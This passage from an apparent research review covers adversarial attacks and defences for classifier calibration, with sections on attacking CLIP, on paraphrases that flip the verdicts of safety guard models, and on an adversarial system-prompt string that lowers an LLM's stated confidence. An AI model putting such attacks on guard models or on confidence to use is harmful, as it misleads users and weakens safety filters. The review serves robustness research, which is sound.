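On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, EV-AT has an average accuracy of 71.84%, compared with 70.29% for TRADES-AWP, the existing method with the highest average accuracy. EV-AT's average AUGRC is 6.52, compared with 7.68 for TRADES-AWP. These averages cover clean and AutoAttack images and four kinds of data augmentation.

IKL-AT is a closer comparison for EV-AT because it uses the same learning rate, schedule, weight perturbation and β. EV-AT's accuracy advantage is almost entirely on clean images, where it scores about 87.7% and IKL-AT scores 84.0%. Under AutoAttack, both are about 56% accurate.

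EV-AT improves the ranking of answers under AutoAttack compared with IKL-AT. With basic augmentation, accuracy accounts for 10.0 points of EV-AT's AUGRC and imperfect ranking adds 0.7, compared with 1.7 for IKL-AT and 0.6 for plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training has a higher AUROC than EV-AT, averaged over clean and attacked images, under three of the four augmentations.

The improvement under attack is smaller in the supplement, which compares all the methods again using entropy as the rejection score. EV-AT's AUGRC on clean images is slightly worse than in the main results, while the other methods' AUGRC is the same, so the main results seem to use a different rejection score for EV-AT. With entropy and 100-step PGD, its AUGRC on attacked images is 13.1 with Cutout, against 13.4 for TRADES-AWP. The difference is larger on clean images, at 2.9 against 3.6.

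EV-AT doesn't always have the best combined AUGRC. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, plain adversarial training does slightly better with Cutout (8.84 against 8.93) and AutoAugment (8.69 against 8.90). On CIFAR-100 with the larger network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT does better than EV-AT (17.5 against 18.0).

Like the rest of the benchmark, these results concern accuracy and ranking and include no ECE, so whether EV-AT is well calibrated remains unknown.

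### Which parts of EV-AT matter?

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of EV-AT to see what each contributes. The table gives their results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with AugMix, along with those of existing methods under the same augmentation. The last two columns average over clean and AutoAttack images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
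|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-AT | 86.9% | 56.2% | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| EV-AT without weight perturbation | 87.0% | 50.0% | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| EV-AT with ordinary cross-entropy on clean images | 83.9% | 55.2% | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| AT | 83.4% | 52.2% | 67.78% | 7.93 |
| AT-AWP | 81.4% | 52.8% | 67.09% | 8.41 |
| IKL-AT | 82.9% | 55.4% | 69.11% | 8.46 |

Part of the gain depends on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Without it, EV-AT is less robust and has a worse AUGRC than plain adversarial training. But AWP can't explain the whole gain, because adding it to plain adversarial training makes the average results worse. The evidential loss also contributes, since replacing it with cross-entropy lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and raises AUGRC by 1.2.

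The special attack, which targets the difference in evidence, matters less and is not needed for good ranking. When PGD increased the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead, average accuracy fell slightly, to 71.26%, but AUGRC improved to 6.38.

The case for comparing logarithms is also weaker than it looks. Comparing the average probabilities directly cut accuracy to 64.64%, but the penalty may have been too weak in that test, because the modified penalty takes logits as its input and probabilities all lie between 0 and 1. The network's accuracy of 91.7% on clean images and only 37.6% under AutoAttack is consistent with a weak penalty. Replacing the modified penalty with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence, while keeping the logarithms, gave 70.61% accuracy and an AUGRC of 7.60. If Sournac and colleagues computed that divergence from the softmax of η, it compares the same average probabilities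 and still works well.

EV-AT is at least cheap. One epoch takes about 363 seconds, close to the 354 seconds for IKL-AT and a third less than TRADES-AWP.

### Are evidential networks reliable under attack?

The 2018 paper that introduced evidential deep learning presented robustness to adversarial perturbations as one of the method's strengths. However, in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) found evidential networks particularly vulnerable to attack and prone to overconfident errors.

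Their remedy, C-EDL, needs no retraining. It makes several altered copies of each image that should keep the same label, and measures how much the network's outputs differ. If they conflict, C-EDL lowers the system's confidence. With this method, the system accepted up to about 90% fewer attacked images. As with CCAT, success means rejecting attacked images, so C-EDL has the same drawback wherever the system needs an answer.

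The objection doesn't directly refute EV-AT, which trains on attacked images to prevent such errors. One of its ablations seems to support Barker and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about evidential networks that work normally. The model trained without the term that compares clean and attacked evidence had only 1% accuracy under AutoAttack, but it also had only 39% accuracy on clean images, so training had probably failed altogether.

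More fundamentally, a network may not be able to learn how much evidence it has. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for second-order distributions, which are distributions over probabilities. This means no loss computed from ordinary labels is guaranteed to score the true distribution better than every other.

The reason is that each training image has one label, which carries information about the class probabilities but not about how certain the network should be of them. For example, the parameters (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) give the same value of the loss term −log(α_y / S) for every possible label. The choice between them therefore depends on the regularisation term and the network's general tendencies.

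The paper's list of settings gives a slightly different loss, the expected negative log-likelihood, which averages −log p_y over the Dirichlet distribution. This loss does depend on strength, but when the average probabilities are correct, increasing the strength always lowers it, however little information the network has. Only the regularisation term then limits the strength.

Defenders of evidential learning have two replies. Sournac and colleagues note that its uncertainty scores often rank answers well in practice, which is enough for rejecting mistakes. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty far from the training data as an intended result of the Dirichlet prior and the regularisation. These replies defend strength as a useful warning signal but don't show that it measures evidence correctly. The theoretical doubt doesn't apply to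 the average probabilities, which can be calibrated or miscalibrated like any other probabilities.

### Training on underconfident examples

Most of these methods try to prevent confident mistakes, but adversarially trained networks are often underconfident on clean images. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, address underconfidence directly. Their attack looks for an alteration that leaves the answer right but makes the network as unsure as possible. It minimises

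cross-entropy with the correct label + λ · cross-entropy with equal probabilities for all classes

With λ = 5 and ten classes, this sum is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.25 and the others have about 0.08 each. In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence. After the attack, its prediction was still correct, but its confidence was 2.3%.

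Inverse adversarial training adds such images to the training set with their original labels. Cheng and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks. Plain adversarial training gave some protection against the inverse attack, because it raises the lowest confidence an attacker can reach. CCAT was more vulnerable, because it trains the network to lower its confidence after small changes to an image. Combining plain and inverse adversarial training gave about the same accuracy under PGD as plain adversarial training alone, and better calibration under the inverse attack for budgets below 0.08.

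CCAT nevertheless had the smallest difference between mean confidence and accuracy under ordinary PGD. But its confidence was low at every attack strength, regardless of its accuracy, so we can learn little from this result about whether its answers are useful.

The evidence for inverse adversarial training is preliminary. The preprint presents its main comparisons only in charts, and two tables meant to hold exact results are empty. An inverse attack built for one network made that network strongly underconfident, by 69 percentage points for a ResNet-18, but did not make other architectures underconfident.

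Inverse adversarial training could plausibly reduce underconfidence on clean images as well. It trains on images that the network still classifies correctly, which are easier than ordinary attacked images and so justify higher confidence. But Cheng and colleagues don't report ECE on clean images or compare their method with temperature scaling. The method could also make the network more confident in its mistakes under ordinary attacks, unless the network learns to distinguish attacked images from easier ones.

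## What happens when the attacker targets the confidence and not the label?

An attacker can raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing any of its predicted labels, so measuring accuracy can't reveal the attack. Adversarial training makes confidence harder to manipulate, but many adversarially trained classifiers are so underconfident that they are poorly calibrated even when nobody attacks them.

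### Harm without a wrong label

A clinic might accept a classifier's confident readings of scans and send the uncertain ones to a doctor. An attacker could then lower the confidence of correct readings, which would give the doctor needless reviews, or raise the confidence of a wrong reading so that the doctor never sees it.

The first attack doesn't require any medical knowledge. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that someone who makes every patient's data look uncertain could overload a hospital with unnecessary tests. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) give the example of a lender that uses a classifier to estimate the risk of default. If the classifier's confidence is wrong, the lender either takes on bad loans or charges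 too much and loses customers. A lender that monitors calibration would notice, but might then have to take the system offline, which could be the attacker's goal.

### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, adapt Square Attack and PGD so that they discard any step that changes the predicted class. They give the attacker four possible goals:

- Underconfidence: bring the probability of the predicted class as close as possible to that of the runner-up.
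- Overconfidence: push the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
- Maximum miscalibration: lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. The attacker has to know the correct labels.
- Random confidence: move each confidence towards a random target, so that the numbers look plausible but mean little.

If a maximum miscalibration attack succeeded completely, a classifier with K classes would have a confidence of 1/K in every right answer and 1 in every wrong one. Its ECE would be 1 − accuracy/K, or 0.99 for a model with 100 classes and 88% accuracy.

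Obadinma and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), neither adversarially trained, on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and a set of German traffic signs. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset with up to 1,000 steps of Square Attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
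|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

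The underconfidence attack cut the ResNet's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.92 to 0.47, and the median attack needed only about 43 queries to the model.

The overconfidence attack lowers the ECE in four of the table's six rows, because these models are right so often that a confidence near 1 is almost correct on average. The attack is still harmful because it also raises confidence in wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ResNet's mean confidence to 0.996, although 12% of the model's answers were wrong. Confidence on those errors must therefore have averaged at least 0.96, and a system that accepts answers with confidence above 0.8 would have accepted at least four fifths of them.

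PGD did less damage than Square Attack, raising the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187 under maximum miscalibration. Obadinma and colleagues think this is because the most effective steps would often have changed the label, so the attack couldn't use them. Low calibration error under this version of PGD is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is secure.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. A detector that analyses image frequencies separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean CIFAR-100 images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. For the overconfidence version of the attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

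### Which defences help?

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two of their own against maximum miscalibration attacks run with Square Attack. The table shows the CIFAR-100 results. Every row is for a ResNet-50 except the last, which covers three adversarially trained WideResNets from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
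| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial attack on attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| RobustBench models | 62% to 69% | 0.137 to 0.190 | 0.209 to 0.248 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection under this attack, which lowers some confidences and raises others.

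The two kinds of adversarially trained model show the compromise that Obadinma and colleagues describe. Their own ResNet, trained lightly to preserve accuracy, was well calibrated on clean images but badly miscalibrated under attack. The leaderboard models' calibration changed much less under attack, but their ECE on clean images was already three to four times that of the undefended ResNet. Obadinma and colleagues therefore consider them unsuitable for tasks that depend on good calibration. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in architecture and pretraining. They also report no test of the leaderboard models with temperature scaling, which usually removes much of such models' calibration error on clean images.

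Calibration attack adversarial training defends against attacks on confidence by training the network on two altered copies of each image. One copy makes the network underconfident and the other makes it overconfident, but neither changes the predicted label. On CIFAR-100, this defence reduced accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training did, but it also protected calibration less.

The second defence, compression scaling, needs no training. It divides the confidence scale into 15 bins and squeezes all confidences into the top three or four bins, so none can be below about 0.73. It had the lowest ECE under attack in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

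That success is due in large part to the models' high accuracy, because uniformly high confidence gives a low ECE when almost every answer is right. Compression also barely changes how the answers rank by confidence, so an attack that ranked wrong answers above right ones would still mislead a clinic that reviews only the least confident cases. Obadinma and colleagues expect much of the original ranking to survive an attack, because raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it, but their tables include only calibration errors, not measures of the ranking.

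The "adversarial attack on attackers" defence slightly changes the logits to send query-based attacks in the wrong direction. Its result is little evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who can use the network's gradients.

### How far can an attacker move a robust model's uncertainty?

Ledda and colleagues argue that special defences may be unnecessary, because adversarial training already protects a model's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and search for the lowest and highest entropy an attacker can reach for each image. The difference is the uncertainty span. A wider span means the attacker can change the model's uncertainty more, whatever the goal.

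Their theory covers two classes. Let z be the true probability of one class, and β the amount by which an attacker can change the network's output. The output that minimises the loss under attack is then

α = z − β(2z − 1)

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network's confidence on the clean image is 0.74. Ledda and colleagues conclude that a robust network narrows the range of confidence an attacker can produce, at both ends. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, and the attacker can push fewer of a robust network's images that far. An attacker who wants high confidence has to start from a less confident prediction.

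Neither part of the argument is complete. With ten classes, an attacker can produce very high entropy without reaching a decision boundary. A probability of 0.19 for the leading class and 0.09 for each of the others gives an entropy of 2.27, while an even split between two classes gives only 0.69. And a lower starting confidence doesn't show that an alteration changes the confidence less. The formula also treats β as fixed, although adversarial training is meant to reduce it. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is limited to two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

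Ledda and colleagues measured the spans of 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet models from RobustBench, using 150 steps of PGD at the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budgets. The mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one model, whose span of 0.15 they consider unreliable because the model's design can hide useful gradients from PGD.

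The comparison included no model with standard training, so the measured spans don't show how much adversarial training narrows them. The search for high entropy also allowed the label to change, so it doesn't exactly match an attack that keeps the label fixed.

The table shows the spans of six models together with their signed calibration error, which is roughly accuracy minus mean confidence. Positive values mean underconfidence. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text and the calibration curves support this reading.)

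| Model | Dataset | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Addepalli 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, Peng 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Gowal 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-L, Liu 2023 | ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
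| ResNet-50, Wong 2020 | ImageNet | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.28 | 2.03 |

Most of the 23 models stayed underconfident even after an attack that raised their confidence, but this can't be relied on. The last model in the table was almost perfectly calibrated on average before the attack and overconfident by 0.28 after it.

Ledda and colleagues also raised the models' confidence on unfamiliar images, which came from ten CIFAR-100 classes absent from the CIFAR-10 training data. For five of the six models, the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth, which also had the widest span on CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so unfamiliar images were usually scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

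### Stable confidence can still be wrong

The findings of Ledda and colleagues are compatible with those of Obadinma and colleagues. An attacker cannot change the confidence of a classifier that always reports 0.5, but that classifier is badly calibrated if it is right 90% of the time.

The leaderboard results are broadly consistent with this. Among the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable spans, those that were more underconfident on clean images tended to have narrower spans (correlation about −0.77).

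Part of this link may come from the scale of the logits. In the one-input example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move an input of 1 anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Over that range, entropy varies by 0.19 for the adversarially trained model and by 0.39 for the ordinary model. The two models differ only by a temperature of 0.5, and their confidence ranges are almost equally wide (0.62 to 0.82 and 0.73 to 0.95). A narrow entropy span can therefore be a by-product of underconfidence, and correcting the underconfidence would widen it.

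But scale is only part of the explanation. Emde and colleagues attacked standard and adversarially trained models without changing their predicted labels. They used a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The table shows ECE, computed with bins that each contain the same number of images.

| Model | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Correct class made less probable |
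|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.235 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevents most of the damage to calibration. The worst attack adds 0.045 to the robust model's ECE and 0.435 to the standard model's. On CIFAR-10, however, the robust model has a higher ECE before any attack than the standard model has after the worst one. Raising confidence improves the calibration of both robust models, as expected if they are underconfident.

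### Certified calibration

An attack gives only a lower bound on how bad calibration can get. Emde and colleagues instead use randomised smoothing to calculate the worst calibration possible under any permitted alteration. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs each through the network and averages the predicted probabilities. A small alteration to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the average can't change much either.

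If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the smoothed confidence is z, then no alteration with an ℓ2 size of up to R can move that confidence outside the range

Φ( Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ ) to Φ( Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With z = 0.8, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the range is 0.63 to 0.91. Halving the noise widens it to between 0.44 and 0.97. More noise gives tighter bounds, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

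A separate certificate ensures that the label can't change within R, so right answers stay right and wrong ones stay wrong. This makes the worst Brier score easy to find. Emde and colleagues use a version of the score that compares only the confidence with 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. It is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest. For one right and one wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0.8 that must stay between 0.63 and 0.91, the score can rise from 0.34 to at most 0.48.

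The worst ECE is harder to find than the worst Brier score, because opposite errors cancel when they share a bin. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and the attacker can set the confidence of one right answer between 0.5 and 0.7, and of one wrong answer between 0.4 and 0.55. Confidences of 0.5 and 0.55 maximise the Brier score, but they fall in the same bin, so the errors nearly cancel and the ECE is only 0.025. Lowering the wrong answer's confidence to 0.45 moves it to another bin and raises the ECE to 0.475.

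Emde and colleagues therefore treat the task as a mixed-integer program that maximizes the ECE by choosing a bin and a permitted confidence for every image. Their solver finds an approximate answer, the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE), which was up to about 0.2 higher than the ECE found by a gradient-based search.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- It applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to process many noisy copies of every image. The evaluation used 100,000 copies.
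- It covers only ℓ2 alterations up to R, and only images whose label is certified at that size.
- The bounds come from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Emde and colleagues set at 0.1%.
- It concerns a particular set of test images and doesn't automatically extend to new ones.

The Brier bound is guaranteed under these conditions, but the ACCE is only an estimate because the solver may miss the worst combination of confidences.

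### Training on alterations that harm calibration

Emde and colleagues also use these measures in training. Adversarial calibration training searches for alterations that worsen calibration, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly, using the usual cross-entropy loss. The Brier version chooses alterations that maximise the Brier score. The ACCE version chooses the alterations for a whole batch together, because calibration error depends on how images are grouped into bins. It takes about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training for smoothed classifiers.

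They fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs. The table compares each method's lowest ACCE among models within three percentage points of the highest certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier version | ACCE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
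| 0.05 | 83% to 86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74% to 78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56% to 59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35% to 38% | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The benefit is small at the two smaller radii. At a radius of 1, the ACCE version lowers the worst-case error by 0.09 and the bound on the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.25.

These gains can come without any loss of accuracy beyond that already caused by smoothing and adversarial training. In one comparison at a radius of 0.5, fine-tuning lowered the ACCE by 0.075 and raised certified accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In another, at a radius of 1, it lowered the ACCE by 0.12 with no loss of accuracy. Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting model, which gave the new methods more chances to produce a good result. But they report that further fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training could not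 match the improvement.

Even the improved bounds are too loose for many uses. If the calibration error could be as high as 0.47, a clinic would know very little about whether to trust a confidence of 0.9. The largest radius in the table is also smaller than the ℓ2 size of about 1.7 that an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can reach on CIFAR-10. The method also improved calibration on three other datasets of small images, but on ImageNet the gains were only one or two percentage points.

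## Do vision-language and language models show the same pattern?

Vision-language and language models partly show the same pattern as image classifiers. Attacks can make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, both wrong and more confident, as they do with ordinary image classifiers. Training text safety filters to ignore changes of wording seems to lower their confidence, which improves calibration if they were overconfident but worsens it if they were already well calibrated. The evidence on adversarial training is much weaker for language models than for image classifiers.

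### What an attack does to CLIP's confidence

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of length 1. To classify an image, an engineer writes a description of every class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and compares the image's vector v with each description's vector tₖ. The logits are the cosine similarities divided by a temperature τ:

zₖ = cos(v, tₖ) / τ

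A softmax turns these into probabilities. The classes can be new to the model, so researchers call this zero-shot classification.

CLIP's temperature τ is about 0.01, which makes its confidence very sensitive to small differences in similarity. With two classes, if the correct class's similarity is higher by 0.05, its probability is 0.993. An attack that reverses this difference produces a wrong answer with the same confidence.

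Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with three methods, including PGD and AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255. On most of the datasets, the attacks lowered CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty. Standard image classifiers, which like CLIP have had no adversarial training, behave the same way under PGD.

### What earlier fine-tuning leaves out

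An established defence, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images and leaves the text encoder unchanged. It uses cross-entropy loss, which pulls the attacked image towards the description of its correct class. Lu and colleagues argue that this discards two kinds of information.

The loss ignores how the image relates to similar classes. A photograph of a wolf also resembles a dog, but the loss counts "dog" and "truck" equally as wrong answers. The softmax also ignores the overall strength of the match, because it depends only on differences between logits. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give the same probabilities as 0.20 and 0.15, although the first image fits both descriptions better.

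Their own method, UCAT, keeps both kinds of information by treating the similarities as evidence, much as evidential training does for image classifiers. Each class gets a Dirichlet parameter

αₖ = exp( (cos(v, tₖ) + 1) / τ′ ), with τ′ = 0.07

If τ′ equalled τ, the class probabilities would be the same as CLIP's. With τ′ = 0.07, they equal CLIP's probabilities after temperature scaling with T = 7, so when there are two classes and one leads by 0.05 in similarity, its confidence is 0.67 instead of 0.993. Raising both similarities by 0.10 leaves the probabilities unchanged but multiplies the total evidence by about four.

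With α′ for the attacked image x′, the training objective is

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x′, y) + λ · KL( Dir(α′) ‖ Dir(α) ) ]

The first term is TeCoA's loss. The second, which the paper calls a reverse KL term, pulls the attacked image's whole Dirichlet distribution towards that of the clean image. The attacked image's distribution comes first in the divergence, which is largest when the first distribution puts weight where the second puts almost none. The penalty is therefore severe when an attack makes the network confident in a class for which the clean image gave little evidence.

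The formula produces enormous amounts of evidence, so the size of α is more useful for comparing images than for judging how much evidence the model has about any one of them. Even if an image had a similarity of 0 to all ten classes, each parameter would be about 1.6 million, and the usual measure of missing evidence would be below one in a million. Lu and colleagues use a different mapping to calculate that measure.

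### What UCAT improves

The main experiments fine-tune CLIP on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets. FARE keeps the attacked image's vector close to the original one, and TGA-ZSR uses text to guide the model's attention.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 64.45% | 0.51% |
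| TRADES | 38.71% | 28.33% |
| TeCoA | 43.83% | 28.74% |
| FARE | 53.00% | 2.33% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91% | 30.52% |
| UCAT | 54.17% | 30.58% |

UCAT makes CLIP far more robust but lowers its clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. Compared with TGA-ZSR, UCAT is barely more robust but is more accurate on clean images. Other tables in the paper list the original CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack as 5.58% instead of 0.51%, which is still very low. The test is milder than the full AutoAttack because it uses only the two PGD-based attacks.

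The averages include TinyImageNet, where fine-tuning raises clean accuracy. On the other 15 datasets, clean accuracy falls from 64.9% to 52.8%. Under attack, UCAT scores lower than TGA-ZSR on satellite images (2.3% versus 11.3%) and tissue samples (29.5% versus 48.0%). But TGA-ZSR's scores there are close to guessing, because the first dataset has ten classes and the second has two. Without these two datasets, UCAT's average under AutoAttack is 32.7% and TGA-ZSR's is 30.7%.

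A test on MS-COCO, whose photographs often contain several labelled objects, supports the argument about similar classes. Lu and colleagues scored each model's top three labels with F1, which combines the share of those labels that are correct with the share of the image's correct labels that they include. Under attack at 1/255, UCAT scored 37.0 and TGA-ZSR 33.4. TGA-ZSR was slightly better on a measure of the full label ranking (38.2 against 37.6), so UCAT's advantage is in the top few labels.

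Adding the Dirichlet penalty to TeCoA's loss raises clean accuracy by ten points, while a penalty on ordinary softmax probabilities raises it by only about one. Reversing the order of the two Dirichlet distributions lowers clean accuracy to 36.72% and AutoAttack accuracy to 24.36%. The flatter scale also seems to matter, since clean accuracy is only 44.98%, close to TeCoA's, when τ′ is set to 0.01.

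### Is CLIP better calibrated afterwards?

The paper has much less evidence on calibration than on accuracy. Lu and colleagues show ECE only in a chart, which covers attacked images after stronger training with ten PGD steps and a budget of 2/255. UCAT has a lower ECE than the earlier methods in that chart, but its accuracy is about 21%, and ECE is a poor test of calibration when most answers are wrong.

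They report no ECE for clean images, so their results can't show whether TeCoA worsened CLIP's calibration on them or UCAT repaired it. They find that the fine-tuned model is less certain than the original CLIP on clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained image classifiers show the same shift, but it need not mean underconfidence, because fine-tuning also lowers accuracy.

### Guard models and changes of wording

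A guard model reads a chatbot's text and estimates the probability that the text is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found in *Guarding the Meaning* that harmless rewording can change the verdict. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

They trained six guard models to be more consistent:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of each chatbot response, then discards those it judges to have a different meaning.
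2. The guard model scores every remaining version.
3. The scores determine one target for the whole set. If a few versions look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so that these outliers don't pull it up. If a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, the 40th.
4. Training moves every score towards the target.

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful alteration and uses the correct label. This method instead averages over paraphrases that another model wrote in advance, and it takes its target from the guard model's own scores. It therefore doesn't correct a guard model that is consistently wrong about a response. Pinneri and Louizos present the method as protection against natural variation in language, not against attackers.

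The table shows ECE on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human safety labels, before and after this training. It also gives the temperature, up to the maximum allowed value of 5.0, that best corrected each model's calibration.

| Guard model | ECE before | ECE after | Best T before | Best T after | ECE after training and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.186 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 0.120 |
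| LLaMA Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.182 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.090 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.428 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.444 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.237 |

The paper's text gives a 35% to 40% reduction in ECE for the LLaMA Guard models, but its tables show about 28% to 35%. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which rises from 68.4% to 71.6% for the smaller model. If that model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence falls from about 0.97 to 0.90, and this decrease accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop in ECE.

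Calibration gets worse for both Granite Guardian models. They were close to well calibrated before training, but afterward their best temperatures are clearly below 1, a sign of underconfidence. The best temperature also falls for both LLaMA Guard models, but they were so overconfident that this improves their calibration. The temperature limit of 5.0 hides any similar change in ShieldGemma. Training for stability therefore seems to lower confidence here, as it does in image classifiers, and whether that improves calibration depends on how overconfident the model was before training.

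Pinneri and Louizos propose that consistent models tend to be well calibrated, but their comparison of training targets counts against this. Using the plain mean of the scores as the target generally produced the fewest changes of verdict among ambiguous responses, partly because models learned to rate nearly everything as safe. Yet average ECE across the six models stayed at about 0.273. The percentile rule allowed more changes of verdict but lowered average ECE to 0.242. The choice of target therefore matters for calibration at least as much as consistency does.

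The paraphrases are another weakness. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted to be close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the genuine paraphrases. If the training sets include sentences with different meanings, the guard model learns to ignore differences that should affect its verdict.

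### Attacks on confidence stated in words

Users of a chatbot often can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it how confident it is. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested whether an attacker can lower this stated confidence without changing a question's meaning. For some attacks, they searched for synonyms, typing errors, or swapped and deleted words that lower it. Another attack adds a string of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. The same string can be reused on many questions.

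The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Averaged over models, datasets and ways of asking for confidence, the results were:

| Attack | Questions with lowered confidence | Average drop on those questions | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
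| Synonyms | 29.3% | 18.5 points | 22.2% | 34.9% |
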